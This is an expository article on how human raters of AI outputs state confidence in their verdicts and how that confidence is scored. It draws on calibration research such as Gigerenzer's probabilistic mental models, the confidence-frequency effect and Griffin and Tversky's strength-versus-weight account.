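# Eliciting calibrated confidence from human raters who judge AI outputs one at a time

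## What raters are asked, and how their confidence is scored

AI developers employ people, called raters, to check their systems' outputs. A rater judges one output at a time, for example as correct or incorrect, or as safe or unsafe. Many developers and researchers also ask raters how confident they are in each judgment.

Psychologists have for decades asked people how confident they are in individual answers, mostly to quiz questions, and people tend to be more confident than their accuracy justifies. The same people are sometimes much more accurate when asked how many answers they got right in a whole series. Anyone who relies on raters' confidence therefore needs to know which of the two estimates to trust, and for what purpose.

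### The rating task

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 people judge the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. The raters could search the web and chose one of five labels. The researchers reduced these labels to "accurate" and "inaccurate" and compared them with the verdicts of more careful raters. On average, 75.1% of individual verdicts were right. Raters could also tick "Can't confidently assess", which the researchers counted as wrong.

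An opt-out box is about the simplest confidence question, but other research teams ask raters to grade their confidence. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had annotators mark each step in a language model's written reasoning as "Faithful" or "Unfaithful" to the source documents, explain any error and rate their own confidence on a five-point scale. Annotators could also tick a box to flag the step for review. The form in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people label pairs of sentences, includes the question "How confident do you feel that you picked the correct label?" with answers from 1 to 6. In *PADMÉ* (2026), annotators who judged pairs rated their confidence as guess, leaning or certain.

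None of these scales is in percent. A rater who circles 4 out of 5 has not said how often such verdicts should turn out right, so nobody can tell whether the rater is too confident. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) made the same objection to a 1958 hearing experiment that used six verbal grades of certainty.

Grades can still show whether more confident verdicts are better. The *PADMÉ* annotators agreed more on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain than on the other 109. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.545 for the 41 pairs and 0.270 for the rest. This is encouraging, although all three annotators could have made the same mistake.

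### Why the answer matters

Developers use human verdicts to train reward models, which learn to predict what people approve of and then guide the training of the main system. Some researchers already use raters' doubt to decide which verdicts to keep. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) manually reviewed every annotation marked "unsure" and dropped it once the review had confirmed the doubt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a softer method, which multiplies each verdict's share of the training loss by a weight based on how consistent the annotators are. A developer could use stated confidence in the same way, but a confident wrong verdict would then distort the reward model more than a hesitant wrong one.

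A rater's doubt can also trigger a second review. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled the actions of AI agents that operate phones and flagged the cases they were uncertain about, and a third expert settled those. This method catches only the mistakes that raters suspect. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that in laboratory studies, typically about 75% of the answers that people gave a 90% chance of being right were right, as were about 80% of those they called certain. If raters of AI outputs behaved like those participants, a developer who accepted every verdict given at 90% confidence without a second review would expect one in ten to be wrong, but about one in four would be.

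Human verdicts are also used to support published claims about error rates. For *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), a single annotator labelled 150 model responses without seeing the automated labels. The annotator agreed with the automated labels on 93 of 100 randomly drawn responses, and on 15 of 25 responses picked from categories that are harder to tell apart. Agreement equals the accuracy of the automated labels only if the annotator is always right. If the annotator was wrong on 5 of the 100 random responses, the automated labels could have been right on as few as 88 or as many as 98. Readers therefore need an estimate of the annotator's accuracy. The annotator's confidence could supply one, but it may be inflated.

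### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a rater judges 50 outputs as acceptable or faulty. After each verdict, the rater states the probability that it is correct, which is the rater's item confidence. The average item confidence is 80%. The developer later compares the verdicts with the known answers and finds that 35 verdicts, or 70%, were correct.

The rater's overconfidence is their average confidence across items minus the proportion of items they judged correctly, here 80% minus 70%, or 10 percentage points. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

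The developer then asks a different question. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, used this wording for quizzes: "How many of the last 50 questions do you think you answered correctly?" The reply is a count judgment. Suppose our rater guesses 34, one fewer than the true count.

The two replies are inconsistent. Fifty probabilities that average 80% add up to 40 expected correct verdicts, whether or not the verdicts are independent, but the rater said 34, or 68%. Gigerenzer and colleagues used the term "confidence-frequency effect" for this kind of gap, in which a person's mean item confidence is higher than their count judgment expressed as a percentage.

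Even a perfect count judgment would not determine how many outputs were faulty. Suppose the rater marked 12 of the 50 outputs as faulty and, as before, got 15 verdicts wrong. If 5 of the wrong verdicts were false alarms and 10 were missed faults, the batch contained 12 − 5 + 10 = 17 faulty outputs. If all 15 were missed faults, it contained 27. If 12 were false alarms and 3 were missed faults, it contained only 3. The rater was right 35 times in each case. A developer who wants a count judgment should therefore ask "how many of your verdicts were right?" and avoid "how many of the outputs were right?", which a rater could take as a question about the AI system.

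### Scoring the confidence

Overconfidence is an average, and an average can hide a good deal. The broader idea is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that prove correct at that level. Of all the verdicts to which a well-calibrated rater gives 80%, 80% are correct in the long run. A single wrong verdict at 80% proves nothing against the rater. To check calibration, researchers sort the verdicts by stated confidence and compute the proportion correct in each group. For the rater above, the result might look like this:

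| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Proportion correct | Confidence minus proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 15 points |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 10 points |
| All | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error, a measure common in machine learning, is the average size of the gap in each group, weighted by the number of verdicts in it and ignoring its sign:

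Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |mean confidence in group − proportion correct in group|

Here the expected calibration error is (10 × 0 + 20 × 15 + 20 × 10) ÷ 50 = 10 points. It equals the rater's overconfidence in this case because none of the gaps is negative. Another rater might give 60% to 25 verdicts, of which 20 are right, and 80% to 25 more, of which 15 are right. That rater's mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so overconfidence is zero, but the expected calibration error is 20 points. Lichtenstein and colleagues listed the formula as a "mean absolute discrepancy score" that two psychologists had proposed in 1961.

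The Brier score measures confidence and correctness together. For one verdict it is

(f − d)²

where f is the stated confidence and d is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A rater who says 90% and is right gets a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. A rater who says 90% and is wrong gets (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which is 81 times as much. The score for a series is the mean of these penalties.

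Under this rule, raters do best on average by reporting the confidence they actually have, which makes it what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. Suppose a rater thinks a verdict has a 75% chance of being right. Reporting 75% gives an expected penalty of 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point exaggeration, and understating by 15 points would add the same amount.

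For the 50 verdicts in the table the Brier score is 0.216. To see whether that is good, it helps to split the score into parts. Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, used a version of this split:

Brier score = c(1 − c) − resolution + calibration error

Here c is the overall proportion correct, so the first term depends only on how often the verdicts are right. The calibration error is like the expected calibration error above, except that each gap is squared. Resolution measures how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. It is the squared difference between the proportion correct in each confidence group and the overall proportion correct, averaged over all verdicts. For the rater in the table, the formula gives 0.210 − 0.007 + 0.013 = 0.216.

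If the rater had given the same verdicts with 70% confidence in each, the Brier score would have been 0.210, slightly better than the actual score. Calibration would have been perfect, but resolution would have been zero, so a developer could not have used the confidence ratings to choose which verdicts to review again. Good calibration alone therefore does not show that confidence ratings are useful. The same problem arose in the safety evaluation with the single annotator, where the AI model that served as the main judge reported high confidence for all the audited responses, including those where the human annotator disagreed. The researchers did not use its confidence ratings. Human raters can also drift toward high confidence in most of their judgments. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), where people compared pieces of AI-generated music, most votes came with fairly high confidence, although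 confidence was higher when a voter preferred the same piece on both of the qualities being judged.

Resolution goes up with any difference in accuracy between confidence levels, even if the rater is less accurate when more confident. The rater above who was right more often at 60% than at 80% has a resolution of 0.01, higher than that of the rater in the table. Before interpreting resolution, it is worth checking that the proportion correct rises with confidence.

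Yates and colleagues found that one group of people was worse calibrated than another but had better resolution. They gave 62 people in China and 44 in the United States the same 29 general-knowledge questions. Both groups got about 68% right, and their Brier scores were close, at 0.226 for the Chinese group and 0.220 for the American one. The Chinese participants were more overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.029 against 0.014, but they were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a resolution of 0.021 against 0.013.

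The Chinese pattern may be the better one for oversight of AI, because adjusting a rater's stated figures can correct overconfidence but cannot add missing resolution. A developer can measure the overconfidence by mixing audit items, outputs whose correct verdict is already known, into the rater's work. Lichtenstein and colleagues described a 1975 proposal to make the adjustment by fitting a straight line to the calibration data. Removing the calibration error entirely would lower the Chinese group's score to about 0.197 and the American group's to about 0.206.

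Some people's stated confidence earns them no better a score than they would get by picking every answer at random and always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Of the American participants, 63.6% beat that score.

All of these measures are imprecise for one rater over a short series of verdicts. With 50 verdicts and a true accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the proportion correct is 6 or 7 points, so one rater's measured overconfidence of 10 points could be partly luck. Pooling many raters gives steadier figures but can hide individual miscalibration. If half the raters are 15 points overconfident and half are 15 points underconfident, the pooled overconfidence is zero.

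### The half-range scale and the hard-easy effect

Most research on quiz questions uses a scale from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty), which psychologists call the half-range method. The scale starts at 50% because a rater choosing between two verdicts should switch if they think the chosen one has less than an even chance of being right. With four possible labels, the lowest sensible answer would be 25%. The alternative is the full-range method, in which the rater gives a probability from 0% to 100% for a fixed statement such as "this output is unsafe". An answer of 20% then amounts to 80% confidence in the verdict "safe".

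Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff used two-choice questions in an influential 1977 paper. Yates and colleagues report that the participants were on average 72.4% confident but only 63.8% correct, an overconfidence of 8.6 points. Overconfidence is larger on hard sets of questions and turns into underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) report that the switch came when people got about 75% of the questions right.

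Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already described much of this work in the 1976 review. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two had a correlation of 0.91. People evidently noticed when questions got harder and lowered their confidence, but not by enough. In two extremely hard tasks, participants guessed whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and whether a stock would rise or fall over three weeks. They were right 53% and 47% of the time, respectively, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

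To check that the pattern did not come from sorting one long test into hard and easy questions afterwards, the researchers also gave a hard test of 50 questions to 48 people and an easy test of 50 questions to another 45. They found essentially the same calibration as before.

The 75% crossover comes from general-knowledge questions with two answers and may not apply to judgments of AI outputs. The effect should still concern anyone who designs oversight, because developers tend to send people the difficult cases. To build their test set, Pham and colleagues sent human annotators only reasoning on which three AI judges disagreed. Jain and colleagues tested a system in which people rate only the sentences that an AI rater is unsure about. The majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6% of all the sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 that the AI rater was unsure about. If raters of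 AI outputs adjust their confidence as little as the quiz participants did, they will be most overconfident on the outputs for which developers need them most.

Psychologists disagree about what produces these patterns. Some blame how experimenters choose the questions, others say people give too much weight to the case in front of them, and others attribute much of the effect to noise in the answers and the limits of the scale. The explanations matter for the hypothetical rater with 50 verdicts, who was 10 points too confident in individual verdicts but was off by only one when estimating how many were right. Does real raters' overconfidence about single outputs also disappear when they estimate how many of their verdicts were right, and if so, why?

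## The view that overconfidence comes from how the questions were chosen

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that people's confidence in single answers is usually about right, and that psychologists had made it look inflated by the way they chose their questions. People who write quizzes like questions that mislead others. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because almost everyone wrongly picks New York, but they would leave out a comparison between Berlin and Rome because the answer is obvious. As far as Gigerenzer and colleagues could tell, no study of confidence in knowledge had ever drawn its questions at random from a defined set.

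If this view were right, raters' overconfidence about AI outputs would depend on which outputs a developer sends them, and a random sample might remove it. The theory of probabilistic mental models develops this idea into an account of where confidence comes from. It also explains why people who estimate how many answers they got right give a lower number than their confidence in each answer implies.

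### How people arrive at a confidence figure

The theory covers only quick, spontaneous judgments. In its standard example, West German students in the late 1980s judge whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants.

A person first tries to answer from memory. Someone who remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can be certain that Bonn is larger. Sometimes simple logic also gives the answer. Someone who knows that Polish cars carry the letters PL can work out that a car marked P comes from Portugal. Gigerenzer and colleagues called this a local mental model, because the person thinks only about the two options and the quantity in question. Confidence is then 100%, but memory occasionally fails and a few of these answers are wrong, so the theory allows for some overconfidence at the top of the scale.

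Usually memory does not settle the matter, and the person has to infer the answer from something else they know. They think of the two cities as members of a larger set that they have experience of, here the cities of Germany. This set is the reference class. They then look for a cue, meaning a fact that tends to go with size. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German league, since big cities are more likely to have one. The person also has a sense of how often the cue points to the larger city, which is its cue validity. For a cue on which city a has the feature and city b lacks it,

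cue validity = p(a is larger | a has the feature, b does not; reference class)

Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated the true validity of the football cue from every pair of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which only one city had a Bundesliga team. The city with the team was larger in 91% of the pairs. The theory assumes that people's sense of a cue's validity is, on average, close to the true figure. The researchers admitted that this assumption was bold, though there is evidence that people register how often things occur together with very little effort.

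The person tries the cues in order, starting with the most valid. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team, so the football cue doesn't help. Four other cues also fail to separate the cities: whether one is a state capital, whether one is in the industrial Ruhr and the other in rural Bavaria, whether one has a shorter licence plate code, and whether the person has heard of only one of them. The person may eventually recall that Bonn was the capital of West Germany. This cue separates the cities, but its validity is modest because people knew that Bonn was small for a capital.

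The search stops at the first cue that points to one of the cities. The person chooses that city and gives the cue's validity as their confidence. If they think capitals of this kind are larger 70% of the time, they say 70%. If no cue points to either city, they guess and say 50%.

The researchers thought people were likely to rely on a single cue when there are many questions or little time. They pointed out that when Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people for every reason for and against each answer, people came up with only about three on average. They left open the question of when people combine several cues.

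A person who follows these steps will be well calibrated on a random sample of questions and overconfident on a sample chosen to be tricky. On 100 random pairs of German cities where the football cue applies, the person says 91% each time and is right about 91 times. If a quiz writer instead picks 100 pairs, including 30 in which the city with the team is the smaller one, the same person again says 91% each time but gets only 70 right. They are now overconfident by 21 percentage points, although their knowledge and reasoning haven't changed.

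### Why a count draws on other experience

According to the theory, when people are asked "How many of the last 50 questions did you answer correctly?", their reference class is earlier quizzes and tests of the same kind, not cities. They also use different cues, such as how well they usually do in such tests or how confident they felt on average this time. Someone who has taken many quizzes knows that quiz writers set traps, and allows for that in the count. They use none of this knowledge when they rate their confidence in a single answer such as "Bonn".

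Gigerenzer and colleagues illustrated the difference with two friends who are expert wine tasters. One offers the other a bottle from his cellar if he can guess where the grapes grew. The guesser can often name a region from the flavour with some confidence. But he knows that his friend sometimes picks an untypical wine to test him, so over many evenings he expects to be right less often than his confidence in each guess would suggest. If his friend secretly switched to a random sample of French reds, the guesser's confidence in each guess would be about right, but he would underestimate his overall score because he would still expect tricks.

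This view makes two predictions about the same person. If the questions were selected to be hard or misleading, the person's confidence in each answer should be too high, but their estimate of how many they got right should be accurate. If the questions are a representative sample, their confidence in each answer should be accurate and their estimate of the number correct too low. In both cases, their average confidence should be higher than the proportion they estimate they got right, which is the confidence-frequency effect. The second prediction is the better test of the view, because no other theory at the time gave a reason to expect people to underestimate themselves on an ordinary set of questions.

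### The first experiment

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 350 questions with two possible answers each. For the representative set, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in every possible pair, for 300 questions in all. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first and whether the zipper was invented before or after 1920.

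After each answer, the students marked their confidence on a seven-level scale from 50% to 100%. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. At the end, they received a large copy of the confidence scale and estimated what percentage of their answers at each level were correct.

On the selected set, the students did little better than chance, with 52.9% of answers right, but their average confidence was 66.7%, an overconfidence of 13.8 points. Even the answers they called certain were right only 72.4% of the time. Yet their estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly were too low by only about 1 in 50 on average.

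On the city questions, the students were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident, so overconfidence had disappeared. The answers they called certain were right 90.8% of the time. But their estimates of how many they had got right were now too low by about 9 in 50. One student's six estimates added up to 152 correct answers out of 300, but the true number was 221. Of the 80 students, 71 underestimated their score on the cities, and they were about as far off in the last block of 50 as in the first. Like raters who never learn which of their verdicts were right, the students received no feedback, so they had no way to find out that this test was fairer than most.

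The counts on the selected set were accurate on average, but 44 students guessed too low, 35 too high and one exactly right. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so any one student's count could have been much less accurate than the average suggests.

The two sets also differed in subject matter, and perhaps people know their own limits better on cities. To test this, the researchers picked 50 of the 300 city questions, each matched in difficulty to one of the 50 general-knowledge questions. On this matched subset, the students were overconfident again, and their calibration curve looked like the one for general knowledge. They had answered these questions mixed in with all the other city questions, without knowing that anyone would analyse them separately. The choice of questions alone was enough to make well-calibrated people overconfident. The matched subset does not answer the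 objection that the representative set was simply easier, since the researchers chose the matched questions for their difficulty.

#### Warnings and prizes

The researchers told half of the students that most earlier studies had found "a systematic tendency to overestimate one's knowledge" and asked them to keep this in mind. The warning made no detectable difference to confidence at any of the seven levels. Psychologists had already found that such warnings do little, so adding one to the guidelines for raters is unlikely to have much effect.

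Half of the students could also win 20 German marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance in their group. Overconfidence was 3.6 points higher on average with the prize, and the increase came from the students who had not received the warning. Accuracy was the same in every group. The researchers had not said what "best performance" meant, so students offered the prize may have tried harder to answer correctly and then felt surer of their answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledged that the theory cannot explain the increase. The result also does not show whether it would help to pay people by a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which rewards honest confidence directly.

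The counts barely changed either. On the city questions, they were 8.4 to 9.7 too low in all four combinations of warning and prize.

#### Accuracy at each confidence level

The estimates from the end of the experiment show that the students did not expect answers marked 80% to be right 80% of the time:

| Confidence level | Answers | Estimated % correct | True % correct | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
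| 100% | 5,166 | 93.0 | 88.8 | +4.2 |
| 91–99% | 1,629 | 82.7 | 81.6 | +1.1 |
| 81–90% | 2,534 | 73.1 | 74.6 | −1.5 |
| 71–80% | 2,950 | 64.3 | 70.1 | −5.8 |
| 61–70% | 3,506 | 57.3 | 65.6 | −8.3 |
| 51–60% | 4,036 | 53.7 | 63.3 | −9.6 |
| 50% | 8,178 | 49.8 | 56.3 | −6.5 |
| All | 27,999 | 64.8 | 69.1 | −4.2 |

The table combines both sets, and six out of seven questions were about cities. At the upper confidence levels, the students' estimates were very accurate. When they felt 81% to 90% sure, they correctly estimated that they would be right a little under three-quarters of the time. At the lower levels, they underestimated how often they would be right.

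Overall, these estimates were only 4.2 points too low. The same students had also estimated how many answers they got right after each block of 50, and for the same 350 questions those counts came to about 53% correct, or 16 points too low. Both questions ask for a frequency, so the theory doesn't obviously explain the difference, and Gigerenzer and colleagues noted that these estimates were less far below the true figures than they had expected. The printed scale may have helped. A student who sees the label "50%" is unlikely to write that only a fifth of those guesses were right, but may well leave most of them out when estimating a total. If so, asking raters how many verdicts they got right at each level of confidence would be better than asking for a single total.

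### The second experiment

The researchers developed parts of the theory after the first experiment, so they needed a fresh test. They recruited 97 new students, made 210 pairs from a new random sample of 21 cities, and reused the 50 general-knowledge questions. This time they told the students, orally and in writing, that when they gave answers a probability of X%, X% of those answers should be correct.

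The instruction did not remove the effect. The students were 71.6% confident and 56.2% correct on the selected set, and 78.1% confident and 75.3% correct on the city questions. Of the 97 students, 82 showed the confidence-frequency effect on the selected set and 83 showed it on the city questions.

Only some of these students gave counts after every 50 questions, as everyone had in the first experiment. The table compares like with like:

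| Questions | % correct | Mean item confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Error of the count, per 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected | 52.9 | 66.7 | +13.8 | −1.2 |
| Experiment 1, representative | 71.7 | 70.8 | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Experiment 2, selected | 56.8 | 71.0 | +14.2 | −2.4 |
| Experiment 2, representative | 74.5 | 79.2 | +4.7 | −5.5 |

The pattern held in this group, but less clearly. The group was somewhat overconfident even on the random sample of cities, and the counts were more accurate than before.

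The researchers also tested whether the confidence scale itself caused the overconfidence. A scale that starts at 50% does not let people say they were probably wrong, whereas a count of correct answers can be as low as zero. They let 47 of the students use a scale from 0% to 100%. Of these, 25 used the lower half at least once, but most of them did so only once or twice in 260 answers. Such answers made up 1.1% of the group's total, and overconfidence was about the same as with the shorter scale.

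#### Shorter series

The other students gave their counts after every 10, 5 or 2 questions. As the series got shorter, the gap between item confidence and the count shrank from 18.9 points to 6.9 on the selected set and from 15.7 points to 3.3 on the cities. Average item confidence and accuracy did not depend on the length of the series, so the counts must have changed.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this. After two questions, people can remember how sure they felt about each and use that to estimate how many they got right, but after 50 they have to rely on how well they usually do. If the gap came merely from people using the two scales differently, the length of the series should not have mattered.

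The counts moved towards item confidence, but this did not always make them more accurate. On the selected set, a gap of 6.9 points implies that people who counted after every two questions expected to get about 65% right, some 8 or 9 points more than they actually got. Counts made after a series of 50 had been slightly too low. On the cities, the same change from 50 questions to two made the counts almost exactly right. A developer who asks raters for a count after every few outputs will therefore mostly get their item confidence in another form, including any overconfidence.

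In *Availability of Information and the Aggregation of Confidence in Prior Decisions*, Treadwell and Nelson (1996) also shortened the series and still found a gap. Gigerenzer and colleagues had found one even with two questions, so the two results are compatible. Treadwell and Nelson also found that confidence in single answers consistently distinguished good performance from bad better than judgments about sets of answers did. This is a reason to keep collecting item confidence even if the counts are better on average.

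#### Certain of every answer

At the end, 67 of the 97 students estimated that fewer than 100% of the answers they had marked as certain were correct. When the researchers pointed out in interviews that this went against the instruction, most of the students replied that they had been certain of each answer individually. They knew that some of those answers would turn out to be wrong, but not which ones, so they could not say which to change.

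When the researchers asked students how they had arrived at their confidence, most cited cues, such as a city being in the Ruhr, where most cities are fairly large. No one mentioned adjusting for how often they tend to be wrong in quizzes. This fits the theory well, and it may also be why the instruction failed, since the instruction told students what their figures should add up to but gave them no new information about any particular pair of cities.

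### Is it a mistake to give two different answers?

If a person is certain of each of ten answers but expects one of them to be wrong, the figures do not add up. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that this mismatch breaks no law of probability. Many statisticians define probability as long-run frequency. For them, a single event, such as "my answer to this question is correct", has no probability, so confidence in it cannot be meaningfully compared with a long-run frequency. Statisticians who accept probabilities of single events, such as Bruno de Finetti, thought that no experience could prove such a probability right or wrong.

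The appeal to de Finetti is the weaker half of the argument, because he required a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. The students' two answers are inconsistent, whatever the facts about German cities.

The argument also does little to help a developer who uses stated confidence to predict how many verdicts will be wrong, because that use treats confidence as a frequency. If confidence is not a frequency, the developer needs audit items to measure how often verdicts at each confidence level are right.

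Gigerenzer supported the argument with a table from both experiments, in which overconfidence of about 15 points disappears when the students estimate how many answers they got right. The table covers only the selected sets. Gigerenzer and colleagues explicitly rejected the conclusion that people should always give estimates of this kind, which the table alone might suggest, and their theory does not imply that such counts are generally better calibrated. Like confidence in individual answers, counts are inaccurate when the questions are not typical of the reference class the person has in mind, and they were badly wrong on the city questions.

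### How people actually count

The confidence-frequency effect itself is well established. In *From local to global estimations of confidence in perceptual decisions*, Cavalan, Vergnaud and de Gardelle found it in perceptual judgments and showed that bad arithmetic was not the cause. In *Demonstrating and eliminating the aggregation effect in physical skill tasks*, Stone, Rittmayer and colleagues (2011) found it when people predicted their success at tossing rings, ping-pong balls and basketballs. They eliminated the effect by changing the base-rate information that people had about the individual case, and concluded that people judge a single throw by its own features and a series of throws by their general ability. This is close to what the 1991 theory predicts.

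People may not estimate how many answers they got right by thinking of earlier tests. In *The confidence-frequency effect* (2014), Fleisig and Zakay gave 40 students in Israel 40 questions on school subjects, with no trick questions. The students were 76.9% confident in their answers and got 70.9% right, but they estimated that they had got only 57.3% right. When asked to explain in writing how they had made this estimate, 29 of the 40 said they had worked it out from their confidence in the individual answers. Typically they counted the answers they were sure of, added about half of those they had guessed, and forgot about many of the answers in between.

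In Fleisig and Zakay's example, a person answering ten questions is certain of three answers, guesses four and is 70% confident of the other three. These confidence levels add up to 7.1 expected correct answers, but the person estimates 5 by counting only the three certain answers and half of the guesses.

The 29 students who counted in ways like these estimated their score at 52.9% on average, but they actually scored 71.3%. The other 11, who relied on a general impression, estimated 68.6% and scored 70.0%. The second group is small, but the large difference suggests that careful counting can be less accurate than a rough overall guess. Very few of the explanations concerned past experience. Four mentioned the student's own ability, and none mentioned how hard the test was.

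This counts against one part of the 1991 theory, but not decisively. Gigerenzer and colleagues had listed average confidence as a possible cue for the count, and people are not always good at explaining their own reasoning. The counting rule also does not fit the 1991 data, at least in its strict form. In the first experiment, the students called 18% of their answers certain and 29% guesses. Counting all the certain answers and half the guesses would give about 33% correct, but the students' counts came to about 53%, so they must have included many of the answers in between.

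People may also forget that guesses are often right. Fleisig and Zakay describe a 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman, who told some participants that their estimate of the share they got right should be at least 50%, since random answers would score that well. Their estimates were then higher than their average confidence in individual answers, the reverse of the usual gap. Because one sentence of instruction could reverse the gap, it probably does not depend only on people's long experience of quizzes.

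Lack of feedback may be another reason for the low counts on the city questions, separate from how the questions were chosen. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (2019) found that people consistently underestimated their overall performance when they received no feedback, compared with when they received full feedback.

### When a random sample is not enough

The theory's central claim is that overconfidence comes from how questions are selected rather than how difficult they are. Gigerenzer and colleagues found support for this in experiments that had puzzled other psychologists. In a 1987 study, people were less often right about upcoming basketball games than about general knowledge, but they were also less overconfident about the games. This is the reverse of the hard-easy effect, but it fits the theory, because nobody can select games for their surprising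 results before they are played. In a 1988 study, people identified 63.5% of letters correctly after a short glimpse and 77.2% after a long one, and were not significantly overconfident in either case.

Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, reports three more tests he had carried out in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In one, 100 students compared famous people from a long list. They were right 57.1% of the time about who had lived longer and 73.5% about who was born earlier. Overconfidence was 5.2 points on the hard questions and 3.3 points on the easy ones, a far smaller difference than the usual hard-easy effect. According to Hoffrage, a later review of 130 data sets also found much less overconfidence on representative questions than on selected ones.

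Another of Hoffrage's tests produced evidence against the theory. Students in Salzburg compared the populations of American cities. One group, given random pairs from the 75 largest cities, was 70.7% confident and 72.3% correct. Another group, given random pairs from only the 32 largest, was 73.6% confident but 61.5% correct, which is 12.1 points of overconfidence even though their pairs were also chosen at random. Each group had only ten students, but the same difference between the two lists appeared in four further groups, where he controlled how often the students' knowledge could distinguish between the cities.

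This is because cues are less useful among the largest cities. A famous city is usually bigger than an obscure one, but fame is a much poorer guide to size when every city on the list is large. The students did not allow for this, and they seem to have become more confident because they had heard of more of the cities on the short list. Hoffrage notes that the researchers who proposed the theory had overlooked this problem when they published it. The limit of 100,000 inhabitants in the original experiments was a convenient round number, and a different limit could have given a different result.

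So random sampling removes overconfidence only if the researcher samples from the reference class in which people learned their cues. For example, a rater who has checked thousands of a chatbot's answers may have learned that answers with detailed citations are usually accurate. If the developer then sends this rater a random sample of answers to rare medical questions, where citations are a much weaker sign of accuracy, the rater may still be badly overconfident, even though the sample is representative of those questions.

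This also makes the theory harder to test. When people are overconfident on a random sample, a defender of the theory can always reply that the sample was drawn from the wrong reference class. Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not worked out which reference class people use. The answer seemed fairly obvious for German cities, but it is not obvious for AI outputs.

Even a sample from the right class can obscure the cases in which people are confident but wrong. Koriat (2018) warned that researchers studying how well people can tell their true beliefs from their false ones may go wrong precisely because they try to draw samples that are faithful to reality, since reality itself may be biased. In the football example, the cue points to the larger city 91% of the time, so confidence looks like an excellent guide. In the other 9% of pairs, the person is just as confident but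 always wrong, yet these pairs barely affect the calibration of a random sample. Among AI outputs, they would correspond to the faulty ones that look sound, which a developer most needs raters to catch.

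## The view that people overweight the case in front of them

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered a different explanation in 1992. They thought that people notice how strongly the evidence points to an answer but pay too little attention to how far they can trust that evidence, as Tversky explained in his research summary *Decision Under Conflict* (1992). For example, someone who reads a glowing letter of recommendation is impressed by its warmth and does not allow enough for the writer's credibility. Griffin and Tversky called the warmth the strength of the evidence and the credibility its weight.

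We should therefore expect people to be overconfident when the evidence is strong but unreliable, and underconfident when it is reliable but not striking. A fluent, detailed answer from a chatbot may convince a rater that it is accurate, even if fluency and detail are poor guides to accuracy on that subject. Drawing the outputs at random would not correct this overconfidence, because the mistake is in how the rater weighs the evidence.

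The same view explains why people expect to get fewer judgments right across a series than their confidence in each one implies. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, quoted Griffin and Tversky's example of a sportscaster who predicts the results of games. He bases his confidence about one game on a comparison of the two teams, but he estimates how many games he will get right from how hard games are to predict, how much he knows and how well he has done before. He might therefore be 80% sure of each of ten winners and still expect to get only six right.

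### Strong impressions from little evidence

The clearest support for this view comes from experiments with coins, where probability theory gives the right answer. A draft article in *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) describes several of them. In one, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw results with more heads than tails and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads.

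Each head is one and a half times as likely if the coin favours heads as it is if the coin favours tails. For each tail, it is the other way round. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, then

odds that the coin favours heads = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Five heads and no tails give odds of about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%, and so do 19 heads and 14 tails. The students gave very different answers for samples that should have made them equally confident:

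| Heads | Tails | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

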